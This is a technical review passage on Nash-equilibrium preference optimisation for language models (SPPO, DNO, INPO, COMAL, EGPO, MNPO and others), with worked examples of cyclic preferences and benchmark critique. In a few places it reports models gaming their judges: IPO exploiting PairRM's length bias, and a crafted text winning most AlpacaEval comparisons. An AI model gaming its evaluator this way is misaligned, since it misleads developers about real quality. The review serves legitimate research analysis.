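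The judge has biases, however. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that PaLM 2 agreed with human choices between TL;DR summaries about 76% to 78% of the time, even on pairs selected because the human raters were confident. The order of the two summaries also affected its choice, which they corrected for by asking twice with the order reversed. Munos and colleagues do not report such a correction, which could matter for results close to 50%. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) describes how such judges also tend to choose longer responses of equal quality. Training on preferences often makes summaries longer, as Lee and colleagues observed in their models.

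These biases could explain some very high win rates. PaLM 2 chose the RLHF model over the starting model in 99% of comparisons, whereas human raters in Lee and colleagues' experiment chose an RLHF model over its starting model only 73% of the time. The two experiments used different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a single judge that consistently favours some feature can choose the same model almost every time even when people are divided. This is a particular problem for Nash learning because, when preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium depends on the size of each margin.

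The judge also compared the models only with one another, and none of them had trained to beat the α = 0.125 model. The table therefore gives no estimate of that model's exploitability, although the max-min objective is defined by a policy's worst opponent. Estimating exploitability would require training a new model to beat the α = 0.125 model, like the adversaries in Go. People would then have to judge the summaries, since the new model might win by exploiting the preference model's errors.

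## Language models trained against their own answers

Nash-MD trains a language model against a mixture of its current and starting versions. Several methods published in 2024 drop the mixture and mainly compare the model's answers with one another. These methods are forms of self-play, so when preferences form a cycle, they face the same problem as the learner in rock-paper-scissors, where each new version beats the last but is no harder to beat.

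### One policy for both players

The older way to find the equilibrium of a preference game is to train two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable with neural networks. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the second policy is unnecessary. They call their method self-play preference optimisation (SPO).

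The proof relies on symmetry and does not require preferences to be transitive. Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule. In the first round they face identical opponents, and swapping the players only swaps wins and losses, so any given answer earns the same payoff for either of them. Both therefore make the same update and start the next round with identical policies. This repeats in every round, so one policy playing itself reproduces the whole history of both players.

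In practice, the policy produces several trajectories (complete runs of actions, or whole responses in the case of a language model), and each trajectory's reward is the share of the others that it beats. A trajectory that wins six of ten comparisons gets 0.6. Unlike the score from a fixed reward model, this reward changes with the policy. A behaviour that beats the policy's usual behaviour earns a high reward at first, but as it becomes common, most of its comparisons are with similar trajectories and its reward falls towards one half.

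If the learning rule has regret R(T) after T rounds, the average of the T policies approximates the equilibrium to within 2R(T)/T. The guarantee covers the final policy only if the learning rule is optimistic. Swamy and colleagues also prove that convergence speeds up from about 1/√T to about 1/T when one option beats every other by a clear margin.

The practical algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. It compares each new run with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones and divides the run's reward equally among its steps. It returns the single policy that did best on validation data instead of the average, so the main guarantee doesn't apply to that policy.

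### A robot that runs in circles

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small decision problems and simulated robots, and compared it with a reward model that they kept updating during training. One experiment directly tested whether the methods could handle a cycle. Three groups of people each had transitive preferences over three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. The game is small enough that its equilibrium is easy to compute exactly. SPO came very close to this equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while the reward-model approach always ended up choosing a single option.

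The second cyclic task used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. Its preference function compares where two runs end. A run loses to any run that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ends further from the centre wins. Eight 45-degree moves lead back to the start, so the preferences form a cycle. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads its end positions evenly over all directions, at some distance from the centre.

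During training, the robot's end position moved in full circles with a radius of about 10. Swamy and colleagues count this as a success because the positions match the equilibrium on average. The vanilla learner's moves in rock-paper-scissors also match the equilibrium on average, at a third each. At any given moment, the robot seems to have headed in one main direction, so an opponent that aimed slightly further around the circle would have beaten it.

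The remaining tasks had no cycles. When a hidden reward determined the preferences, SPO generally learned at least as quickly as the reward-model approach. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, SPO did worse in some environments, probably because it had no model to average out the noise. SPO did better when the robot had to maximize reward while staying below a limit in the last quarter of each run. The experiments didn't include language models.

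### SPPO on one prompt

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method for language models independently. Its full name is the same as SPO's, so they abbreviate it as SPPO. For single responses to a prompt, both methods start from multiplicative weights:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η Wₜ(y))

Here Wₜ(y) is the win rate of response y against the current model's own responses. Rescaling the probabilities would require a sum over every possible text, so SPPO turns the update into a regression. It takes logarithms, replaces the logarithm of the unknown rescaling factor with η/2, and trains the new model π to minimise

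[log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(Wₜ(y) − ½)]²

An answer that wins half its comparisons should therefore keep the same probability. Suppose the model gives four answers to a prompt. The table below shows the percent chance that the answer in each row beats the answer in each column. Each answer's win rate includes a comparison with itself, counted as a tie, as in Wu and colleagues' formula.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | Win rate | Target for η = 1 | Probability multiplied by |
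|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 40 | 90 | 65% | +0.15 | 1.16 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 57.5% | +0.075 | 1.08 |
| D | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 27.5% | −0.225 | 0.80 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so these preferences contain a cycle. The equilibrium is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C, but the first update favours A because A has the highest win rate against the current mixture. If training continued on this prompt, A would become more common, which would raise C's win rate, and later updates would favour C. Within a round, SPPO gives each answer a single number, which cannot represent a cycle, so it can respond to the cycle only when the win rates change between rounds.

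The final model may not converge, because multiplicative weights converges only on average. So Wu and colleagues' theorem covers the average of all T models, with a step size η of about 1/√T. In their experiments, they trained for three rounds with η set to 1,000 and evaluated the individual models.

With η = 1,000, the targets in the example would be +150, 0, +75 and −225. Wu and colleagues made only one pass over each round's data, with a small learning rate, so the models probably never came close to these targets. The η/2 shortcut is also inaccurate when η is this large. For the four answers, the exact value that η/2 replaces is 0.51 instead of 0.50 when η = 1, but about 649 instead of 500 when η = 1,000. Exact multiplicative weights would then lower C's probability instead of raising it.

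The choice of training data makes it even harder for the model to respond to cycles. Wu and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt but trained only on the best and the worst, to allow a fair comparison with other methods. In the example, these would be A and D, so training would leave out B and C and therefore most of the cycle. Wu and colleagues also split their roughly 60,000 prompts into three parts and used a different part in each round. The model never returned to a prompt after its answers had changed, so it could learn to switch from A to C only by generalising from other prompts.

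### SPPO's results

The preferences came from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two responses at a time. Wu and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to be transitive. But the condition they give is that its margins need not add up, and preferences can be transitive without being additive. PairRM can express cycles, but it may not do so often.

The main benchmark for SPPO was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Because such judges favour long responses, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, calculated with a regression. SPPO raised this rate from 17.1% to 28.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct, and from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the Mistral model's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, its score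 fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round and ended at 7.59.

In one ablation, Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from only the two selected answers instead of all five. Two answers cannot form a cycle, yet the final length-controlled win rate was almost the same, at 28.3%. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on information about cycles, although all five answers still determined which two were selected.

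They also used PairRM to compare the models from different rounds. Each newer model beat the earlier ones, so the test showed no cycle between models in three rounds, but it could not have revealed cycles between answers to a single prompt.

### Losses that compare two answers

The other methods avoid the unknown rescaling factor by working with the difference between two answers, in which it cancels. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Let g(y) = log(π(y)/b(y)) measure how much more likely response y is under the model π than under a baseline model b. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss is

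−log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, with βg(y) as the score. DPO on a fixed dataset therefore cannot represent cycles.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from each response's win rate against the current model, as SPPO does. In the theoretical version, DNO, the model learns to match the difference between two responses' win rates, and the average of the resulting models converges to the equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update beats the previous model, which they call monotonic improvement. This is little reassurance in a game with a cycle, because the vanilla learner in rock-paper-scissors also beats its previous version at each update.

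The practical version of DNO uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the model from the start of the round as the baseline. GPT-4 scores several of the model's responses and one that GPT-4 wrote, and training uses only pairs with a large gap in score. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that this filter is meant to make the DPO loss a reasonable approximation. The loss treats the preferred response as certain to win, but two win rates can differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Because scores always put the responses to a prompt in a consistent order, the training data could not contain a cycle within a prompt, even though the method was motivated partly by cyclic preferences.

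Online IPO, from Calandriello and colleagues, uses the starting model as the baseline and a squared error with a fixed target:

[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) − 1/(2β)]²

The target is the same for narrow and clear wins, but its average over many comparisons reflects the win rate. Each win raises g(y) by as much as each loss lowers it. Answer A in the earlier example wins 65% of its comparisons and loses 35%, so its average target is (0.65 − 0.35)/(2β), or 0.15/β. This has the same form as SPPO's target, but online IPO needs only one comparison for each pair.

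The original, offline IPO applies this loss to a fixed dataset and so learns to beat the policy that produced the data. The online version draws both responses from the current model throughout training, and Calandriello and colleagues prove that its loss is stationary exactly at the equilibrium of the regularised preference game. Using the DPO loss instead changes the solution, and they found that with two possible answers, this equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if both answers are equally preferred.

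*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced INPO, which also learns from individual comparisons. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) write out its underlying update in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. This update is the regularised multiplicative weights described earlier for rock-paper-scissors, with the win rate Wₜ(y) as the payoff. Like the online IPO loss, the INPO loss is a squared error with a fixed target, but it measures g(y) partly against the previous model, to keep each step small, and partly against the reference policy, to counteract the outward spiral.

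| Method | What the loss fits | Source of the responses | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Each response's win rate | Model at the start of the round | Same model |
| DNO in practice | Which response has a clearly higher score | Model at the start of the round, plus GPT-4 | Model at the start of the round |
| Online IPO | Which response wins, with a fixed target | Current model | Starting model |
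| INPO | Which response wins, with a fixed target | Model from the previous round | Previous and starting models |

SPIN is also called self-play, but it always ranks human-written responses above the model's own earlier ones, so it trains the model to imitate human data rather than find the equilibrium of a preference game.

### The 2024 scores

The table gives the main results for language models. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

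| Method | Trained model | Source of preferences | Could it express a cycle within a prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | PairRM | Yes | AlpacaEval 2.0: 17.1% to 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM | Yes | AlpacaEval 2.0: 22.9% to 38.8% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4 scores | No | AlpacaEval 2.0: 7% to 33% |
| Online IPO | Summarisation model, 770M | Trained preference model | Yes | Beat Nash-MD in 62% of comparisons |
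| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on example responses | Pairwise preference model | Yes | AlpacaEval 2.0: 42.6% |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because their starting models and sources of preferences differ. DNO had the most outside help, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra responses and scored the candidates during training. AlpacaEval then used the same model as both judge and opponent. DNO's 33% came from a six-round run.

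Wu and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because they trained the same Mistral model with SPPO, DPO and IPO on PairRM's preferences. SPPO reached 28.5%, compared with at most 24.2% for their repeated DPO, 23.8% for IPO, and 26.4% for a DPO model published by the company Snorkel. SPPO's loss may well be better at fitting this kind of data. But PairRM preferred the final IPO model to the final SPPO model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long responses, which IPO had learned to exploit.

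### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) adds an optimistic step to INPO, which improves the guaranteed convergence rate from 1/√T to 1/T. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's margins according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

Hu and colleagues adapted the approach to image generators. They cite rock-paper-scissors as a reason for abandoning the Bradley–Terry model, but they replace INPO's squared error with a logistic loss like DPO's. They describe this loss as a practical substitute for matching the exact difference in win rates, because it mainly teaches the model which image should win. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on human choices between images and report better results than earlier preference-based methods.

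Tsai and colleagues provide the most detailed check of an earlier method, practical DNO, and know of no other independent re-implementation of it. They ran their experiments in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. They used GPT-4o to score responses, supply extra ones and judge the results, and also as one of the two opponents. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. When larger open models did the scoring, the gain was 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

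Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o favoring responses similar to its own. The Mistral model's responses also became more than five times as long, and Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the length adjustment still works for responses that long.

In their ablations, the Llama model's rate was 6.9 points lower without the extra GPT-4o responses. Practical DNO also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, and a run without these scored 9.9 points lower than a matching run. Tsai and colleagues suggest that without the old pairs, the model may return to behaviour that training had already penalised. That would be forgetting, like that of the StarCraft agent trained by self-play, but they measured only overall scores. They also trained each version only once, and results from the two learning rates they tried differed by 5 to 10 points against an older version of GPT-4, so both drops could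 have other causes.

GPT-4o scored all the responses to a prompt side by side, so this training data could not contain cycles within a prompt either. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on non-transitive preferences or evaluate the average of the models, which the equilibrium guarantee covers.

### A benchmark with one opponent

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent, so it can't reveal a cycle, which needs at least three members. A benchmark of this kind can even give a lower score to a model that handles a cycle well. Suppose the opponent always gives answer B from the earlier example. A model that always gives A wins 80% of the time, even though it would lose 60% of the time to a model that always gives C. The equilibrium mixture wins only 50% of the time against B, so it would score 30 points lower than the exploitable model.

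A higher score also has more ordinary explanations, such as fresh training data in each round, a strong teacher or longer responses. Tsai and colleagues cite a score of 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO, which gives each response a single score and so cannot represent cycles. SPPO reached 38.8% from the same starting model. The two training runs may have differed in other ways, but the SimPO result shows that a model can score this well without a method that represents cycles. Tsai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a program won 86.5% of its comparisons by answering every prompt with the same specially crafted text.

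## Getting the final language model to converge

The guarantees for SPPO and DNO cover the average of all the models that training produces, but a developer normally deploys only the last one. Storing all the models from 42 rounds of training would take 672 gigabytes if each had 8 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter.

### A favourite that keeps changing

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou et al., 2024) tested several methods on a cycle of three answers. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy chooses A and C with probability 4/11 each (36%) and B with probability 3/11 (27%). With a step size of 5 and exact win rates, plain multiplicative weights changes the paper's initial policy as follows.

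| Updates | A | B | C | Best reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | C | 64% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 78% | A | 68% |
| 6 | 93% | 2% | 5% | B | 85% |
| 10 | 2% | 97% | 1% | C | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 1% | 99% | A | 79% |

The model keeps shifting from the answer it favours to the one that beats it, and after ten updates it is much easier to beat than at the start. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, SPPO and iterative IPO cycled in the same way, while iterative DPO jumped between policies that nearly always gave a single answer. INPO converged to a policy away from the equilibrium because of its KL penalty.

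### How far the penalty moves the equilibrium

Suppose the reference is the starting policy in the table and the penalty strength β is 0.1. The earlier condition for the penalised equilibrium, π(y) ∝ r(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β), then gives a policy that answers A 27.5% of the time, B 28.0% and C 44.5%. An opponent that always answers C beats this policy 53% of the time.

Although the reference favours B, most of the extra probability goes to C, which ends up more common than in either the reference or the true equilibrium. This happens because playing B incurs little penalty and C beats B.

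The error can be far larger than three percentage points when the reference rarely gives a good answer. Suppose a fourth answer, D, always beats the other three, and the reference gives it one time in a million. With β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium makes D only about e⁵, or 148, times as likely as it is under the reference, so the model answers D about 0.015% of the time. With β = 0.01, it would almost always answer D. Weakening the penalty therefore reduces the bias, but it also slows convergence, as in rock-paper-scissors.

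### Moving the reference policy

COMAL keeps the penalty and moves the reference instead:

1. Find the equilibrium of the game with a penalty for leaving the current reference.
2. Make that equilibrium the new reference.
3. Repeat.

In the example, the first round ends at the policy found above, 27.5%, 28.0% and 44.5%. The second round uses that policy as its reference and ends at 35.9%, 23.9% and 40.2%. The KL divergence between the true equilibrium and the policy starts at 0.122, then falls to 0.021 after the first round and 0.004 after the second. Liu and colleagues prove that this divergence never increases, however strong the penalty is, and that the final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

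Most of the computation goes into the first step, solving each penalised game with regularised multiplicative weights, a method that INPO approximates for language models. According to the method's convergence bound, shrinking the distance to the penalised equilibrium a hundredfold takes at most about 470 updates for β = 0.1 and 46,000 for β = 0.01. For a language model, each update involves generating answers, comparing them and training on the results.

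Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, developed a similar method, MPO, which replaces the reference on a fixed schedule. Its update maximises the win rate minus two penalties, one for leaving the reference and one for leaving the previous policy:

πₖ₊₁ = arg max_π [win rate of π − β KL(π, r) − (1/η) KL(π, πₖ)]

With exact win rates against the current policy, this is again regularised multiplicative weights, with step size η/(1 + ηβ). If η is small enough, each update shrinks the distance to the penalised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ. By the theorem, the sequence of references then approaches the original equilibrium, provided each stage runs long enough.

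In the version for language models, Wang and colleagues also use the reference as the opponent, so that they keep only one extra model in memory, and they replace both at the same time. Because the win rates against a fixed opponent don't change between replacements, exact updates from one reference to the next add up to a single step of plain multiplicative weights. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this rule, which spirals outward in the table.

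MPO still improved the models. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on safety prompts and scored its answers with a separate model, where lower scores mean safer answers. The score on one dataset fell from 6.37 to −11.38 in three rounds, compared with −4.18 after training on the same prompts against a fixed opponent. MPO also did worse when the reference was kept fixed. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory, but updating the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point, which could improve its safety score even if it gets no closer to an equilibrium.

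### Looking ahead

Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), from Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, keeps the reference fixed and adds a trial step:

trial: π̂ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · r(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ))

real: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · r(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ))

With exact win rates, each pair of steps multiplies the bound on the distance to the penalised equilibrium by 1 − ηβ, and η doesn't have to shrink along with β, as it does in regularised multiplicative weights. For three answers, a hundredfold reduction takes at most about 325 pairs of steps when β = 0.1 and 3,200 when β = 0.01. Both figures are upper bounds, so the real difference could be smaller. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the method without the trial step was about as fast as EGPO when β was large, and EGPO's lead was greatest at β = 0.01.

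EGPO can also approach the original equilibrium with a fixed reference if β is very small. The proof requires the starting policy and the reference to be uniform over all possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a pretrained language model.

Optimistic multiplicative weights drops the reference altogether. The trial step reuses the win rates from the previous trial, so each update needs only one new set of comparisons:

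trial: π̂ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ₋₁))

real: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ))

The first optimistic method for language models, a 2025 extension of INPO, has a guarantee only for the average policy. Later that year, Chen and colleagues proved that the final policy of the rule above converges to the original equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. The linear rate begins only after an initial phase in which the policy may oscillate. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability, but unlike earlier proofs, it doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique.

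The guaranteed rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, which is 3/11 in the three-answer example. If an equilibrium spread its probability evenly over a thousand answers, the guaranteed rate would be about 20 million times lower, all else equal. Chen and colleagues don't think their bound is tight.

| Method | Final policy converges to | Main condition | Extra work |
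|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | An equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the starting model can give | Many updates for each new reference |
| MPO, as analysed | Original equilibrium | The first reference gives every answer positive probability | One stored model and enough updates between replacements |
| EGPO | Penalised equilibrium | The step size shrinks as the number of answers grows | Two training steps and two sets of comparisons per update |
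| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original equilibrium | An equilibrium gives every answer positive probability | Win rates stored from the previous trial |

### Answers that training never samples

All these proofs assume the algorithm has access to the win rate of every answer. In practice, a developer learns about an answer only if some model generates it. An answer like D, which the reference gives once in a million samples, would probably not appear in a run of 100,000 samples, however good the update rule is.

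Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that this can make INPO extremely slow. They construct a preference game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy up to round T stays a fixed distance from equilibrium as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, this rules out success with about 6,700 samples. For β = 0.01, it rules out success with 1.8 billion. The result is for a worst case, and at β = 0.1 the formula rules out nothing. But it shows that weakening the penalty to reduce the bias can make the equilibrium much harder to find, because the equilibrium may then depend on answers that the reference hardly ever gives.

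Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds an explorer policy that looks for opponents in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pair answers from earlier policies with answers from the explorer, and estimate how often each answer beats the current policy.
2. Train the next policy to fit the regularised update on these pairs, with an extra term that raises the probability of the current policy's own recent answers. This term keeps exploration from destabilising training.
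3. Choose a new explorer for the next round.

The explorer resembles AlphaStar's exploiters, except that it is used to find gaps in the data rather than ways to win. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β. To train Llama 3 8B Instruct, they replaced the search for an explorer with an approximation that needs less computation, and they report that this version beat the other methods they tested for the same amount of computation. The improvement suggests that exploration helps in practice, but it doesn't show that the other methods failed because they lacked it.

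### Images and uneven win rates

Hu and colleagues apply preference games to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps. The probability of the finished image is too hard to compute, so they instead penalise departures from the reference model over the whole sequence of steps. This penalty is never smaller than the one on finished images, so it may keep the model closer to the reference than intended. They describe their update as optimistic mirror descent, but the formula is the ordinary regularised step, without a forecast of the next payoff. Because they use a logistic loss, the convergence results for regularised multiplicative weights don't carry over directly.

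*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* changes the players' objective to make them risk-averse. A risk-averse player prefers an answer that wins half the time against every opponent to one that always beats half of them and always loses to the rest, even though both have the same average win rate. In the three-answer cycle, B has the most uneven results (90% against A and 10% against C), so risk aversion makes it less attractive at the old equilibrium.

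With this adjustment, the two players' payoffs generally no longer add up to a constant, the property that lets one policy represent both players. The paper proves that self-play still works for a broad class of risk measures, and that the final policy of an extragradient method converges. But the rate depends on β − 2λ instead of β, where λ is the strength of the risk adjustment. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.03, the guaranteed convergence is 2.5 times slower for the same step size, and at λ = 0.05 convergence is no longer guaranteed. More risk aversion therefore requires a stronger penalty, which adds bias. In the experiments, risk-averse models gave safer answers with no statistically significant loss in win rate.

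### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The requirement that an equilibrium use every answer is strict because, as in the three-answer examples, each answer it uses must win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium. A page of random letters would therefore have to do as well against the equilibrium as a careful reply. COMAL's condition has the same problem because language models give even nonsense a tiny positive probability. Restricting the game to sensible answers helps only if none of them is clearly worse than the rest. The proofs for COMAL and optimistic multiplicative weights are therefore of little use for real text, although the methods may still converge there.

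EGPO's theorem has no such condition, but its step size can be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1) for N possible answers. With a thousand answers and β = 0.1, the bound on the number of pairs of steps needed for a hundredfold reduction rises from 325 to about 92,000. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁴⁷ texts of 100 tokens, so the permitted step size is effectively zero. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary step sizes in their language-model experiment. They also replaced the uniform sampling the method requires with high-temperature sampling from the current model, because most uniformly random texts would be meaningless.

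Nobody has exact preference probabilities either. EGPO's theorem allows for random error by adding a term of 4σ² log(3N)/β to the bound, where σ² measures the noise. A single comparison gives 0 or 1, so σ² is at most 1/4, and averaging n comparisons divides it by n. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, keeping the extra term below 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per answer at every step. The term covers only errors that average out to zero. If the preference model consistently favours long answers, training converges to the equilibrium for those biased preferences.

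The proofs also treat each answer's probability as a separate number, whereas training a neural network on one answer changes the probabilities of many others. Chen and colleagues simulated games with 100 answers and policies stored in neural networks. SPPO, MPO and the optimistic version of INPO failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. These methods solve a small optimisation problem at each update, and the researchers suspect that the ten gradient steps they allowed were too few. Optimistic multiplicative weights did best, but the researchers lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

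In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the implementation made more difference than the choice of algorithm. EGPO's best model beat the reference 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for MPO. But Nash-MD won only 55% of the time when the researchers used an existing policy-gradient version instead of their own. These win rates were measured with the same preference model that provided the training signal.

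They also describe the preferences as non-transitive, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Both models beat the reference, so this isn't a cycle. The results for the best models put all six methods and the reference in a consistent order.

### Looking for cycles during training

None of these papers reports a cycle in language model training. Wang and colleagues show that standard methods converge poorly on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and Liu and colleagues show the same on their example with three answers.

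Liu and colleagues' language-model experiment was more likely to reveal a cycle than SPPO's three rounds, because they trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds and went through the same prompts seven times. Repeated IPO, which cycles in their simulation, improved fastest at first but fell behind after one pass through the prompts. Its answers also rapidly got longer. INPO's win rate began to fall after five passes. COMAL, whose reference policy they updated at the start of the third pass, kept improving until the sixth.

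These declines could have many causes, and the researchers suggest that INPO may have overfitted or begun to converge. Their curves average each model's win rate over the best models from seven methods, which could hide a cycle between successive models. A direct test would compare a model's answers to the same prompt at many points in training and check whether answers that were once common become common again.

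COMAL's best model beat INPO's in 51.3% of 805 comparisons, less than one standard error above half, so the result doesn't show whether moving the reference helped. It did better against repeated IPO, winning 55.9%. The preference model used in training again judged the comparisons, and no one trained a new opponent against the COMAL model.

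## Populations of opponents for language models

Nash-MD, INPO and COMAL keep at most two older models besides the one in training, whereas AlphaStar's league stored almost 900 players. Four recent projects choose opponents for language models in other ways. One of them, Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), trains on preferences between answers. The other three use games in which fixed rules decide who wins. In two of those, the language model writes programs that play the game instead of playing it itself.

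### More than two players in the preference game

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the preference game from two players to n. All the players answer the same prompt, and player i maximises

P(yᵢ beats the other n − 1 answers) − β KL(πᵢ, r)

In the idealised algorithm, each player starts from the geometric mean of its opponents' policies and reweights it:

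πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [∏ πⱼ,ₜ(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η · average win rate of y against the opponents)

The product and the average run over all players except i. This update doesn't quite match the objective, because an answer that always comes second of three never beats the whole group but wins half its pairwise comparisons.

Adding players also changes nothing here if they all start from the same policy. The geometric mean of identical policies is that same policy, and the average win rate against them is the win rate against that policy. The update is therefore ordinary multiplicative weights, which has a guarantee only for the average policy.

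The practical version uses the model's own past. In each round, the current model writes pairs of answers, a reward model picks the better one, and training minimises a loss which, in its squared-error form, is

[log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − Σ λⱼ log(πₜ₋ⱼ(y⁺)/πₜ₋ⱼ(y⁻)) − target]²

The weights λⱼ set the influence of each past model. Wu and colleagues call these models opponents, but the models generate none of the answers being compared and serve only as the baseline. This baseline can still dampen a cycle. In the earlier toy model of rotation, splitting the baseline equally between the last two policies reduces the growth in squared distance from 1% to about 0.15% per step at h = 0.1, so the path still spirals outward, but much more slowly.

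A second version trains three models side by side, each with its own reward model and with the other two as its baseline. Because the models optimize different rewards, the game is no longer symmetric, and the convergence proof doesn't apply.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
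| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| MNPO, past models | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |
| MNPO, three reward models | 56.0 to 59.6 | 50.3 to 51.2 | 7.07 to 7.52 |

The version of MNPO with past models scored 53.3, 54.3, 57.3 and 57.4 on AlpacaEval with one, two, three and four players, so the third player seems to help and the fourth hardly at all. But INPO is already a three-player method by Wu and colleagues' way of counting, because its loss has two baselines. In the second round, the two most recent models are the previous model and the starting model, which are also INPO's baselines. MNPO's lead over INPO may owe as much to tuning, because the researchers searched over MNPO's history weights but took INPO's settings from the INPO paper.

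Wu and colleagues suggest that MNPO does better partly because it can accommodate non-transitive preferences. The experiments can't support this, because the preferences came from reward models, whose scores cannot form a cycle. A majority vote among the three reward models could contain a cycle, but each player learned from only one of them. The gain from adding a third reward model (1.8 to 3.9 points on AlpacaEval) more likely comes from combining the different qualities that the reward models score highly. Wu and colleagues compare a related version, which uses outside models as opponents, to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from several others.

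### Best responses written as programs

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) normally train a neural network as each new best response. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a program instead. One iteration of their method, CSRO, goes as follows:

1. Play all the stored programs against one another and find the equilibrium mixture of the results.
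2. Write a prompt containing the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the mixture or a summary of what they do.
3. Ask the language model for a program that beats the mixture.
4. Test the program against the mixture. If it loses, report the score to the language model and ask for a better version, up to ten times.
5. Add the program to the population.

Suppose the population has two programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors. One always plays rock, and the other plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move. The second wins nearly every round against the first, so the equilibrium consists entirely of the second program. A language model can read that program's code, work out that it will answer rock with paper, and write a program that rotates through rock, scissors and paper. The new program wins every round after the first, but it is just as predictable,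 so a later program can beat it in the same way.

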